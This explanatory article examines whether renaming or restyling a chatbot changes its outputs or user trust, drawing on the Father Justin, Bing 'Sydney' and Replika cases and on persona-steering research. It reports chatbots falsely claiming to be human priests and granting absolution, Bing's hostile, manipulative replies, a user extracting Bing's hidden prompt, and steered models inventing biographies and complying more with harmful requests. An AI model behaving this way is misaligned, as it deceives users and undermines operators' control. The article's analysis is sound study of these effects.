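# Does changing an AI's name and appearance change how it behaves or is trusted?

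## What does it mean to change an AI's name and appearance?

The company that offers a chatbot (its operator) can change the chatbot's name and appearance without changing the program that writes its answers. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many operators rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and present it to the public as a character of their own, or persona, with a name, a look, a manner of speaking, and perhaps a title and a backstory. Relabelling means changing the AI's name, picture, dress or title while keeping the same model.

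Some AIs are relabelled after complaints. The AI priest "Father Justin", for example, lost its title and collar after Catholics objected. Companies also change an AI's appearance for branding. OpenAI, Meta and other firms gave their AI products cute mascots in 2026 to make them seem more "approachable, distinct and trustworthy", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Lee's *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (2026). The law can also force changes. Alibaba and ByteDance told users that they would switch off customisable AI characters in July 2026, just as Chinese rules on humanlike AI came into force, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Removing personas goes further than renaming them. Finally, some operators want to keep users from mistaking the AI for a human. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell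 and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, allows operators to give the model another name and personality but forbids them to have it claim to be human when a user sincerely asks.

### The layers of a chatbot

The lowest layer of an AI product is the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn input text into output text. One set of weights can serve thousands of products. If nobody supplies a persona, the model answers as the Assistant, the default helpful character its developer trained it to play.

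The system prompt comes next. It contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each marked with its source: OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user, the model itself or a software tool. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and may not know that the others exist. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) note in *Position is Power* that the model's developer writes some instructions and the company that deploys the model adds more, sometimes without any single party seeing them all. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) gives examples of such instructions, including a role for the model to play, a ban on medical, financial or legal advice, and an order never to reveal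 the instructions.

Many products also look up information before the model answers. *TAMUSA-Chat* (2026) describes a university chatbot in which a program converts the user's question into a list of numbers and finds the three stored passages whose numbers are closest. The program combines these passages with the question and a system prompt that stresses accuracy and honesty, and the model answers from the combined text. The web page where people type is a separate component.

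Filters outside the model block or alter certain messages, so researchers who want to study the model's own behavior have to turn them down first. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a study of how models respond to people seeking help, set Microsoft's content filter to its minimum and warned that commercial assistants built on the same models may behave differently.

The interface comes last: the chat window with its display name, picture, colours and voice.

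The layers above the weights can make a measurable difference. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave seven systems the same test questions through the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites and through the API, the direct connection that software developers use. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. When the researchers added publicly circulating copies of the system prompts to the API requests, the answers became about as inconsistent from one run to the next as those on the websites, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. Part of that gap may exist because the companies run slightly different weights in the two places, which outsiders cannot check. "Interface" in the title means the entire chat product, including its hidden instructions, so the result is not evidence that a new picture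 changes an answer.

### Interface change and prompt change

Changing an AI's name or appearance can affect the model's output only if it changes the text the model reads. A prompt change does this before the conversation begins, whereas an interface change alters only what the user sees.

| What changes | Does the model receive it? | Route to the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, uniform, colours | No, unless the product also sends the model the image | Through what users type |
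| Display name above the chat | No, until a user types it | Through what users type |
| Sound of the voice | No, if separate software reads the finished text aloud | Through what users say |
| Name or title in the system prompt | Yes, in every conversation | Direct |
| Name or personality that the user picks in a settings menu | Depends on how the operator built the product | Direct, if the software copies the setting into the prompt |

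The last row is easy to get wrong because a settings menu looks like part of the interface. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders. With every message, the software wrote the current slider values into the prompt, along with a definition of the behaviour each value called for, so moving a slider changed the prompt. Users can also change the names and looks of OpenAI's assistants called Dots. Renaming one is a prompt change if the chosen name goes into the prompt, and an interface change if the name only appears on the screen.

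Giving finished text a new synthetic voice is an interface change, but switching from a text product to a voice product may also change the instructions or software. *Not the Same Protector (2026)* compares how four models respond when a user may need protection. Each model gave medical directives in all 30 cases through the text interface, and again when the researchers sent voice input through the bare API. In the companies' own voice products, the counts fell to 25, 25, 21 and 10. Speech alone therefore cannot account for the drop, and something else in the voice products probably does.

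### A worked example: "Dr. Emma" becomes "Account Helper"

A hypothetical bank rents a model and launches it as "Dr. Emma". The chat window shows a photograph of a smiling woman in a dark blazer. The system prompt begins with "You are Dr. Emma, a financial wellbeing adviser" and includes instructions to use a warm tone and not to recommend particular investments. A retrieval program searches the bank's help pages, and a filter blocks any reply that contains a full card number. Some customers then complain that they thought Emma was a real person with a doctorate. The bank changes the name to "Account Helper" and replaces the photograph with a plain icon.

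In the first step it changes only the interface. When a customer types "Should I move my savings into the two-year account?", the model has the same weights and receives the same text as it would have the day before, including the system prompt and help pages, so the chance of any particular reply is the same. The prompt still contains the old name, so a customer who asks Account Helper what it is called may well get the answer "Dr. Emma". Nothing in the model's input reveals the mismatch. OpenAI says that, in applications built on its API, the assistant cannot determine how its messages relate to what the end user sees.

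What can change is the question. People may confide in a doctor with a kind face ("I feel sick about my debts and I don't know who to ask") and send a plain icon three words about overdraft fees. For the first message of a conversation, and leaving the filter aside, one can write this as

$$P(y \mid v) = \sum_x q(x \mid v)\; p(y \mid s, d(x), x)$$

where *y* is the reply, *v* is what the customer sees, *x* is what the customer types, *s* is the system prompt and *d(x)* stands for the help pages that the question calls up. The term *p* is the model and *q* is the customer. The appearance *v* occurs only in *q*. Any effect of the new icon on the replies has to pass through the customer's typing, and if one holds the typed message fixed the effect is zero. The old name can take the same route: anyone who opens with "Hi Dr. Emma" has put the label into the model's input, whatever the system prompt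 contains.

In the second step, the bank edits the system prompt to "You are Account Helper". This changes *s* itself, and because the model produces each word based on all the text before it, the reply to an identical question can change directly. The reply may change only slightly or not at all, so the bank has to measure the effect while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If it also deletes the request for a warm tone, nobody can tell whether a colder reply came from the new name or from the missing instruction.

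Old labels can also remain in places the bank may overlook. If a help page ends with "Still unsure? Ask Dr. Emma!", the name returns to the model's input whenever the retrieval program picks that page. If the bank had trained the model further on sample conversations signed by Dr. Emma, the weights would contain traces of the name that editing the prompt could not remove.

Anthropomorphic cues are features that invite people to see a machine as humanlike. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into identity cues such as a face or a gender, linguistic cues such as small talk, expressions of emotion and pronouns, and behavioural cues such as timing and emoticons. The bank's first step removes the photograph, the human name and the title, but leaves every "I'm so sorry to hear that", since those words come from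 the model. Even removing all these cues might not stop customers from seeing the machine as humanlike because, as Díaz and colleagues note, people do this with systems that have no obvious humanlike features, just as they see happy and sad faces in car headlights.

### Four outcomes

Whether the bank's relabelling "worked" depends on which of four outcomes one looks at.

Model behaviour is the text a model produces in response to a given input. Stated trust is people's reported belief that the system is able, honest and well-meaning. Reliance is whether people follow, check or ignore the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) also distinguish trust as an attitude from reliance as observable behaviour in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They call it over-reliance when people accept wrong advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. Harm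 is damage, such as a needless fee, a missed payment or a night of worry. Díaz and colleagues distinguish harm from hazard, a condition that creates the potential for harm. By that definition, a misleading title is a hazard even when it harms nobody.

A change in one of the four does not always change the others. In the bank's case, customers may trust the service less after the interface change even though the model responds to any given message as it did before. An edit to the prompt can also make the advice worse without affecting trust, if no customer notices.

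The link from trust to reliance is better supported. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of AI support for industrial tasks, cites much research that treats reliance as a consequence of trust. But people also rely on systems they don't much trust, sometimes because they have no alternative. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more but relied on AI more. They rated the experts higher on knowledge, while the AI had the social advantages. In the *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) experiment, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants in every condition switched from approving to rejecting after talking to the AI, and a warmer style made no significant difference to reliance. Trust in the AI's competence did predict reliance, so the two are still loosely linked.

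Reducing customers' reliance on an AI can prevent some harms and cause others. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's customers ask for advice and the model gets it wrong for 50 of them. If 80 per cent follow Dr. Emma, 40 people act on bad advice. If only 60 per cent follow Account Helper, and they are no better at telling good advice from bad, that number falls to 30. But the number who follow correct advice also falls, from 760 to 570, so 190 more people reject advice that was right. Whether overall harm falls depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which trust surveys don't measure. Some harms don't depend on reliance at all. For example, an insulting reply hurts a customer who never meant to take the advice.

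### Mere surface, or a lever?

Some people expect a new name and appearance to change an AI only superficially, while others expect a deeper change. Askell and Carlsmith write in line with the first view. They allow a business to present Claude as "Aria from TechCorp" but insist that the model keep its core identity and principles. This is what Anthropic wants from its model, and they admit in the same document that training does not always achieve it.

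The other view is that a label affects both the model and the user. The most confident advocates of the claim about users work in marketing. Allen Adamson, a branding consultant quoted in InternetUA's *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the mascot story, says that people do not fear a thing they have named. As for the model, Neumann and colleagues found that six commercial models treated the same demographic description differently depending on whether it appeared in the system prompt or in the user's message. The descriptions were of the user, not the model's persona, so the finding only hints that a persona's name would matter, but it does show that a few words in the system prompt can change what a model writes.

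The surface view is necessarily true in one narrow case, where the model never receives the new label and the user types what they would have typed anyway. Outside that case, experiments can test it. Meta evidently expects it to be false for users, since it has put its mascot on billboards and in television advertisements.

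## What happened when companies changed a chatbot's persona?

Several companies have changed a chatbot's persona in public, sometimes overnight, and users posted what it wrote before and after. Each change is a natural experiment, meaning that no researcher arranged it but its effects can be studied by comparing the chatbot's earlier and later writing. The comparison isolates the effect of a new name or appearance only if nothing else changed at the same time. Something else did change in all three cases here, so each case first requires working out which layers changed and which stayed the same.

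### "Father Justin" becomes "Justin"

Catholic Answers is a non-profit that explains and defends Catholic teaching. On 23 April 2024 it put a talking 3D priest on its website. Visitors asked questions aloud, and a language model supplied the answers. Jon Sorensen, the organisation's chief operating officer, told The Pillar, a Catholic news site, that the project cost about $10,000 beyond staff time and that thousands of people had tried it during six months of testing.

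The priest was the team's second persona, after a Franciscan friar named "Brother Geppetto", according to Christian (2024), *Catholic Answers 'no less resolved' to use AI after 'Father Justin' brouhaha*. The developers turned the friar into a parish priest but left the Basilica of St Francis of Assisi in the background. Sorensen said they made the change because parish priests are more common and a friar might seem to favour one school of spirituality. In Catholic Answers' launch announcement, its IT director Chris Costello described the intended tone as "authoritative yet approachable" and was confident that users would not mistake the AI for a human. The character had a grey beard and a black cassock and sat among chirping birds, according to Catholic News Agency's *Catholic Answers pulls plug on AI priest 'Father Justin'*.

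The chatbot's replies to The Pillar's questions also included a life story, with 25 years as a priest and a post in the Diocese of Assisi. Sorensen thought his team had probably written much of this in advance. He said a backstory "helps to create AI guardrails" because the model strays less from a well-thought-out character.

Instructions that describe a priest could plausibly keep a model nearer to Catholic subjects, because it continues text in keeping with what came before. But priests also forgive sins, so the same description makes absolution a natural reply to anyone who begins "Bless me, father". When one tester confessed to anger about chatbots in inappropriate places, the character prescribed three Our Fathers and then recited the formula of absolution, according to *The rise and fall of the AI 'Father Justin'*. The Pillar's interviewer also obtained absolution. Katie Conrad, an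 English professor in Kansas, got the character to claim that a living bishop had ordained it and that it could absolve her and marry her, according to a report in *America* magazine.

The most widely shared mistake had less to do with the priesthood. The Pillar asked whether one could baptise a baby with Gatorade, a sports drink, in an emergency, and the chatbot's answer was yes. Catholic teaching requires water. It also lets a lay person baptise in an emergency, so the correct answer is the same whether a priest or a lay person gives it. There was therefore no reason to expect a lay title alone to correct the mistake.

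Complaints arrived within hours. At about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 24 April the character stopped responding, and a few hours later it returned as plain "Justin" in a button-down shirt. In *Just "Justin" for Now*, the organisation's president, Check (2024), explained that the organisation had chosen a priest "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority" and to show respect for the clergy. It was dropping him because many people objected and the character was distracting from the answers. Sorensen did not necessarily share the objections but wanted to avoid scandal. Neither man said the change was meant to improve the chatbot's answers.

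#### Before and after

Two writers questioned the chatbot both as Father Justin and as the later "Justin". *Electric Priest*, in The Lamp, describes one writer's conversations with it. Over about two hours of ordinary conversation, Father Justin said clearly that it could not confer sacraments or forgive sins, though other people pushed harder and got the absolution formula. When the same writer returned, "Justin" denied being a priest and declined to give a blessing. The writer then argued that lay people can baptise, so Justin, as a lay person, could baptise the writer. Justin replied that it was "not a real man, but a virtual assistant".

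Al-Sibai's *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers* reports a similar reversal. As Father Justin, the chatbot had insisted it was a real priest living in Assisi, "as real as the faith we share". After being defrocked, it became Justin and said it was an AI and a "lay theologian" who had never held any office in the Church but had devoted a lifetime to study. The lifetime of study was also fictional, so the new persona still had a false biography, though a more modest one.

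These answers make it very likely that Catholic Answers changed the chatbot's prompt as well as its clothes. With new clothes alone, the chatbot would probably have kept calling itself a priest, just as Account Helper kept calling itself "Dr. Emma". The relabelling therefore seems to have worked quickly, at least in changing what the chatbot wrote about its own identity.

It is much harder to tell whether the lay title also stopped the sacraments, because the developers were correcting faulty answers in the same days. Sorensen had told The Pillar that over the next couple of days he wanted to fix the holes people were finding "and probably change the character". Check also promised quick corrections in his statement, and said nobody had expected a user to seek absolution from a computer graphic. Wykes (2025), a priest and columnist, writes in *AI* that the developers stopped the absolutions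 with a patch before they removed the priestly title. If this second-hand account from a year later is right, the lay title did not stop the absolutions.

Father Justin had also refused on some occasions, though its persona was the same as when it complied. When reporters for OSV News, whose tests America published, asked whether it could forgive sins, it claimed that power "as a Catholic priest". They then asked it directly to hear a confession, and it declined, saying that the sacrament requires a personal encounter. It congratulated another user who said she planned to marry her brother, but by her third try the reply included a warning against incest, according to her post on Know Your Meme's *Catholic Answers' AI Priest "Father Justin"*.

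With answers this variable, a few conversations after the change prove little. Suppose Father Justin had granted absolution to one in three people who asked. The chance that *n* people in a row would all meet a refusal from the *unchanged* priest is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n$$

which is 44 per cent for two people and does not fall below 5 per cent until the eighth. The one-in-three rate is invented, but the published tests of the later Justin amount to a handful of exchanges, and the testers did not repeat the confession that had caused the trouble. Even eight refusals would only show that something had changed. They could not separate the new title from the patch.

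Check told Christian that critics had objected to a combination of the responses and the character. Removing the collar and the title can fully resolve the complaint that a machine should not pose as a priest, but programmers still have to fix the responses, such as what the model writes about baptism. Nobody seems to have surveyed users' trust before or after the change. Check was not worried about the organisation's reputation, and curiosity at least was high, with about 1,000 people an hour using the app on the afternoon of 24 April, according to Catholic News Agency.

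Within a week of the scandal, Deseret News (2024) described the app's "virtual apologist" as wearing a blazer and open-necked shirt. A notice called it "a fancy search engine" and directed people with personal struggles to their pastor. The same notice appears on Catholic Answers' *Introducing Virtual Apologist Justin*, which adds that Justin speaks Spanish and works only on desktop computers. Wykes found the app still online in April 2025.

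### Bing and its hidden name, "Sydney"

In early February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. The screen showed the name Bing, but the chatbot sometimes told users that its real name was Sydney, according to AI Business' *Microsoft Curbs Bing AI Chatbot After Weird Behavior*. Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot and appeared in its system prompt. That month, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to print its instructions, which included an order not to disclose the name.

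Some of those replies were alarming. The chatbot told one user that his marriage was unhappy and that he was not in love "because you're not with me". When another user tried to correct it about the year, it replied, "You have not been a good user." Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* includes both replies. Prakash (2023) cites an exchange in which the chatbot claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" after learning that the user was a journalist.

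Microsoft blamed Bing's behaviour on long conversations, not on Sydney, which many people came to speak of as a second personality underneath Bing. In a post quoted by MSPoweruser, the company said that after 15 or more questions the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and that users could provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended. On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft argued that most people would hardly notice, since the vast majority found their answer within five turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 messages or more.

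The limit works on a part of the model's input that the bank example left out. There the formula covered only the first message. At turn *t* of a conversation the model also receives everything that came before, so the probability of a reply is

$$p(y_t \mid s, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where *s*, *x* and *y* have the same meanings as before and the subscripts number the turns. A new name for the chatbot would alter the system prompt, *s*. The cap leaves *s* alone and keeps *t* from going above five.

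The model's earlier replies become part of its input. A sulky sixth reply makes a sulkier seventh more likely, because the model is continuing a conversation in which one party is already sulking. A user who keeps asking about hidden feelings also makes such replies more likely. By turn 20, the conversation can easily influence the model more than a few lines of instructions about tone. Clearing the conversation leaves the model with only its instructions, including whatever name they contain.

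The evidence therefore suggests that the cap on conversation length helped more than any change of name, though it rests largely on Microsoft's own account. The company published no count of hostile replies before and after the cap. Some of the failures also don't obviously come from long conversations, since a model can be wrong about the year in its first answer. Five days later, Microsoft raised the cap to six turns per session and 60 per day, with 100 per day to follow, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. The higher the limit rises, the less it can explain any lasting improvement, and the more likely it becomes that unpublished changes to the model's instructions or weights contributed.

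Microsoft said in February 2023 that it was phasing out the name "Sydney". If that meant deleting the word from the chatbot's instructions, it was a prompt change. It may have helped, but it happened in the same period as the cap, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects. Microsoft publicly renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in November 2023, too late to explain any improvement that spring.

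### Replika: the same name and face, different behaviour

Replika is a companion app whose users name and design an avatar and talk to it as a friend or romantic partner. In early February 2023, the company removed erotic role play, a feature for paying subscribers, without warning. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The companions kept their names and faces, but they now rejected advances they had accepted the week before. Users who had never paid for the feature also complained that their companion's personality had changed.

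The Replika case is the reverse of the Father Justin case, and it has much better data. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used language models trained on labelled text to sort the posts by sentiment, and a word list to find mentions of mental health problems. Their study, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

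| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Negative posts as a share of all posts | 25% | 38% |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that contain the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The sixfold rise in negative posts partly reflects a fourfold rise in posts overall. The share of posts that were negative (the second row divided by the first) rose by about half. That is still a large shift, and it did not happen in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Two of the researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, blamed on changes to the companion in 60 and on its complete loss in 40. The software was therefore imprecise, but where the sadness was real, it was nearly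 always about the update.

De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after study is correlational. People who post on a Replika forum are probably among its most devoted users, and angry threads attract more angry posts. They therefore ran experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update to their own companion. In one experiment with 320 participants, half imagined that the companion had turned cold and refused to spend time with them, and the other half imagined that it thought and acted as before. On a scale from 0 to 100, mourning averaged 51 for the cold companion and 8 for the unchanged one. When participants also read that they could go back to the original, mourning for the cold companion fell to 39.

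The offer had the opposite effect on people whose companion had not changed, raising their mourning from 8 to 16. The researchers suggest that the offer made them suspect a hidden difference. Operators that advertise an "original version" to reassure users may therefore make some of them more doubtful.

A further experiment with 302 users tested improvements to the companion. When its language understanding improved, participants' sense that it was no longer the same companion rose from 18 to 46, although they agreed that the app had become more capable. The score was 57 when the improvement allowed the companion to love more than 600 other users at the same time. Participants evidently judged whether the companion was the same more by their relationship with it than by the quality of the product.

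The most relevant comparison for relabelling comes from a supplementary experiment in which participants imagined changes to a companion. They considered the removal of its facial expressions less disruptive to its identity than coldness or the loss of erotic role play. This suggests that behaviour matters more than appearance to people attached to a companion. It is only indirect evidence about new names and faces, because the changes were imagined and a face without expressions is still the same face.

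Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, offers a theory that would explain the pattern. In this theory, long-term users come to know a particular AI through three kinds of information: how to recognise it (a face, a voice), how it usually behaves, and what it is to them, including their shared history. After an update, they weigh what has stayed against what has changed. How much each feature counts depends on the relationship, so one altered habit can outweigh an unaltered face. One testable prediction is that, with attachment and overall similarity held constant, a change to a feature that counts heavily should weaken the user's sense that it is the same AI more than an equally large change to a peripheral one. Ru states that no experiment has yet tested the whole process. The theory is also about AIs with physical bodies, for which chatbots like Replika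 are the nearest available evidence.

Users of other apps have reacted similarly. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when 19 platforms altered or ended people's AI companions. Across these events, Reddit posts expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking immediately after the change. Several of these effects were larger when the company had removed features that sustained the relationship. In one of the events, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The product was still called ChatGPT, but some users mourned GPT-4o as a friend.

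The study by Do and colleagues included a change only if it had drawn a documented negative reaction or the companion had disappeared altogether. The study can compare badly received updates with one another, but it can't show how often changing a persona upsets people, because it leaves out relabellings that nobody minded.

Replika probably made at least part of the change with a filter, since forum posts include tips for getting around one. Wider complaints about personality suggest that the prompt or the weights may have changed too, but outsiders cannot check. The name and face, which a relabelling would replace, stayed the same, but this did not persuade these users that they still had the same companion. In March 2023 the chief executive decided to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were", and the company restored the old behaviour.

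### The three cases by layer

None of these companies publicly ran a controlled test, changing one layer at a time and asking each version the same questions.

| Case | Layers that changed | What stayed | Result | Main obstacle to a firm conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father Justin, April 2024 | Name, title and dress; almost certainly the prompt; corrections to faulty answers | The 3D talking format and the subject; probably the weights | The chatbot stopped calling itself a priest and declined to bless | Corrections and relabelling came together, and few people tested the new version |
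| Bing and "Sydney", 2023 | Length of conversation first; "Sydney" phased out; product name in November | The name Bing, until November | Microsoft credited shorter sessions with keeping the chatbot on topic and in tone | No published counts, and unknown changes to the instructions and weights |
| Replika, February 2023 | Behaviour, probably through a filter and perhaps the prompt or weights | The companion's name and avatar | Negative posts rose from 25% to 38% of the total; many users felt they had lost their companion | Forum users are unusually attached, and the experiments used imagined updates |

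## How can a name change what a language model writes?

Catholic Answers, Microsoft and the company behind Replika each changed several things at once, so their cases cannot isolate the effect of a name. A researcher can isolate it by sending a model the same question hundreds of times, changing one line of the system prompt and counting how often the answer changes. In the cleanest experiment of this kind, the model almost completely reversed its answers on one task when one sentence told it which AI it was, but its ratings on another task changed only slightly.

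### From a name to a probability

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, which is higher the better that token would continue the text so far. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_w(c)}}{\sum_u e^{z_u(c)}}$$

Here *c* is all the text so far, *z<sub>w</sub>(c)* is the score of token *w*, and the sum runs over every token *u* in the vocabulary. The software picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

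The system prompt is part of *c* at every step. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. At each layer, the model updates a token's activations using those of the tokens before it. It then computes the scores for the next token from the latest token's activations. The name "Emma" in the first line of the hypothetical bank's prompt can therefore influence a word several hundred tokens later.

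A name can have a large or tiny effect on what a model writes. If a customer asks "What's your name?", the line "You are Dr. Emma" changes the word "Emma" from almost impossible to almost certain. If the customer asks what an overdraft costs, the name is still in the input but probably has little effect, because in most of the text the model learned from, the size of a fee doesn't depend on who is explaining it.

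Comparing such effects requires a common unit. Suppose a reply either recommends the two-year account or doesn't, and a new label changes the probability of a recommendation from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>. The odds are the probability of a recommendation divided by the probability of none, and the effect of the label is the shift in the logarithm of the odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

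If a label raises the probability of an answer from 50 to 60 per cent, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5, and the log odds rise by the natural logarithm of 1.5, which is about 0.41. The same shift would raise a probability of 90 per cent to 93, and a probability of 1 per cent to 1.5. These increases are 10, 3 and 0.5 percentage points, but the label multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time. When the two answers are single tokens, the log odds equal the difference between their scores, so Δ measures how much the label changed that difference.

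### The Assistant is also a character

A language model has no character of its own before developers train it to be helpful, and can continue a pirate's speech as readily as a nurse's notes. Developers give it the Assistant character by training it further on selected conversations, on human judgements of its replies and often on a written specification, until it reliably writes what a helpful assistant would write.

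Marks, Lindsey and Olah have proposed a "Persona Selection Model" to explain this. As *R$^2$A* (2026) summarises it, the first stage of training equips a model to simulate many personas, and later training and the conversation together shape which one it expresses. On this view, "You are Justin, a lay apologist" is evidence about who is speaking, and it competes with the training that makes the Assistant the most likely speaker. *R$^2$A* also distinguishes selecting a persona from realising it. This distinction is useful for job titles, because a prompt can select a doctor's persona without giving the model a doctor's knowledge.

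A new name could leave the Assistant behaving as before, or it could replace the Assistant with a different character. Operators usually want the first. Developers have trained the Assistant to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests, and a different character may not behave the same way.

### Measuring the distance from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this difference in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked each model the same 240 questions under each prompt. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies in which the model had taken on the role, which gave them a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They also averaged the activations over replies in the model's ordinary character.

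These points varied most along nearly the same direction in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were towards one end, and consultants, reviewers and evaluators were towards the other. The default Assistant was about 3 per cent of the range from the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the default Assistant minus the average for the fully played roles.

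They then used steering, which adds a multiple of the axis to a model's activations as it writes, to test whether the axis affects the output. They gave models 50 roles that resemble the Assistant and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, the models tended to do the job while keeping their own identity. Qwen, prompted to act as a debugger, still said it was Qwen, made by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. When steered away from the Assistant, it called itself "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer" and claimed over a decade of experience. A model playing an economist said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the debugger called itself "C-17" and prayed to a god of code.

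The models differed in the identities they invented. Qwen was the most likely to claim a human life, Gemma preferred nonhuman names, and Llama split evenly between the two. The nonhuman names included "AccountBot". A model that is far enough from the Assistant can evidently produce a false biography like Father Justin's even when nobody has written one into the prompt.

Prompts can move a model along the same axis without steering, an artificial intervention that no operator performs by editing a name. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then asked a harmful question, the model complied more often if its first reply had been further from the Assistant. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Which character replaces the Assistant also matters, since a demon gave more harmful replies than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

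Users can also move a model away from the Assistant without renaming it. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code and drifted away from it when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in how close a model was to the Assistant, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A long, strange conversation like those with Bing may therefore go wrong partly because each new message is strange, as well as because of what came before.

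The Assistant persona also varies by language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the measurement on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the Spanish axis matched the English one at 0.91, and the Swahili axis matched it at only 0.38. Two separate English measurements agreed at 0.97. In languages with less text on the web, the model's default state was also closer to the role-playing end. The same new name might therefore move the model away from the Assistant persona more easily in Swahili than in English, though Yoo and colleagues did not test names.

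### What a persona keeps

A position on one axis gives little detail about which parts of the Assistant remain under a new name. To get that detail, researchers use sparse autoencoders, programs that break activations into thousands of "features", many of which match a recognisable idea. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code. Turning a feature up or down changed the model's output accordingly.

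In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with four personas in a small model, Gemma-3-4B. They used system prompts of the form "You are X" to tell the model it was a janitor named Jamy, an English teacher named Jane, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy. For contrast, they also had the model write stories that had their own characters.

The personas kept many of the Assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of replies from the Assistant and from every persona, including the dog. Another, related to being an artificial system or language model, was active in 47 to 99 per cent of replies, depending on the persona. Characters in stories had less in common with the Assistant. For example, the feature for validating feelings was active in at most 2.2 per cent of the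 stories.

The personas added features for their own subject and tone, plus a state that Danilov and colleagues named Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes from a character's point of view. One of the mode's two main features was active in 4 per cent of the Assistant's replies, 45 per cent of Jane's and nearly all of the janitor's, the robot's and the dog's. Jane's style was also the closest to the Assistant's. The pattern broadly held on a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

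For the bank, this suggests that a polite adviser with a human name would be mostly the Assistant with some additions, and that renaming her "Account Helper" would remove only those additions. This is a guess based on two small models and four personas. The prompts also gave each persona an occupation or a species, so the name "Jane" may have had no effect on the result.

The immersive state sometimes appeared without any persona. Its main feature was active in 23 per cent of the ordinary Assistant replies to users who expressed stress and 16 per cent of those to users who expressed anger. Some of these replies included stage directions. An operator who removes a theatrical persona from the prompt may therefore still see theatrical replies to distressed customers.

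### Habits that come with a character

If a label helps select a character, it may also bring out behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this by planting habits in a model. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people, half with a helpful character and half with a dismissive one. In 2,000 of the stories, somebody tells the helpful character not to do something, and the character abruptly starts talking about bees. In another 2,000, the dismissive character reacts to the same kind of request by talking about crows. The remaining 4,000 contain neither the request nor the habit. The researchers repeated the training with the animals swapped to make sure that bees were not simply easier to learn.

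After training, when researchers told the ordinary Assistant not to do something, it produced the helpful character's habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive character's about 10 per cent. When a system prompt made the same model dismissive, it produced the dismissive character's habit more often than the helpful one's. The weights contained both habits, and the persona in the prompt determined which one appeared more often.

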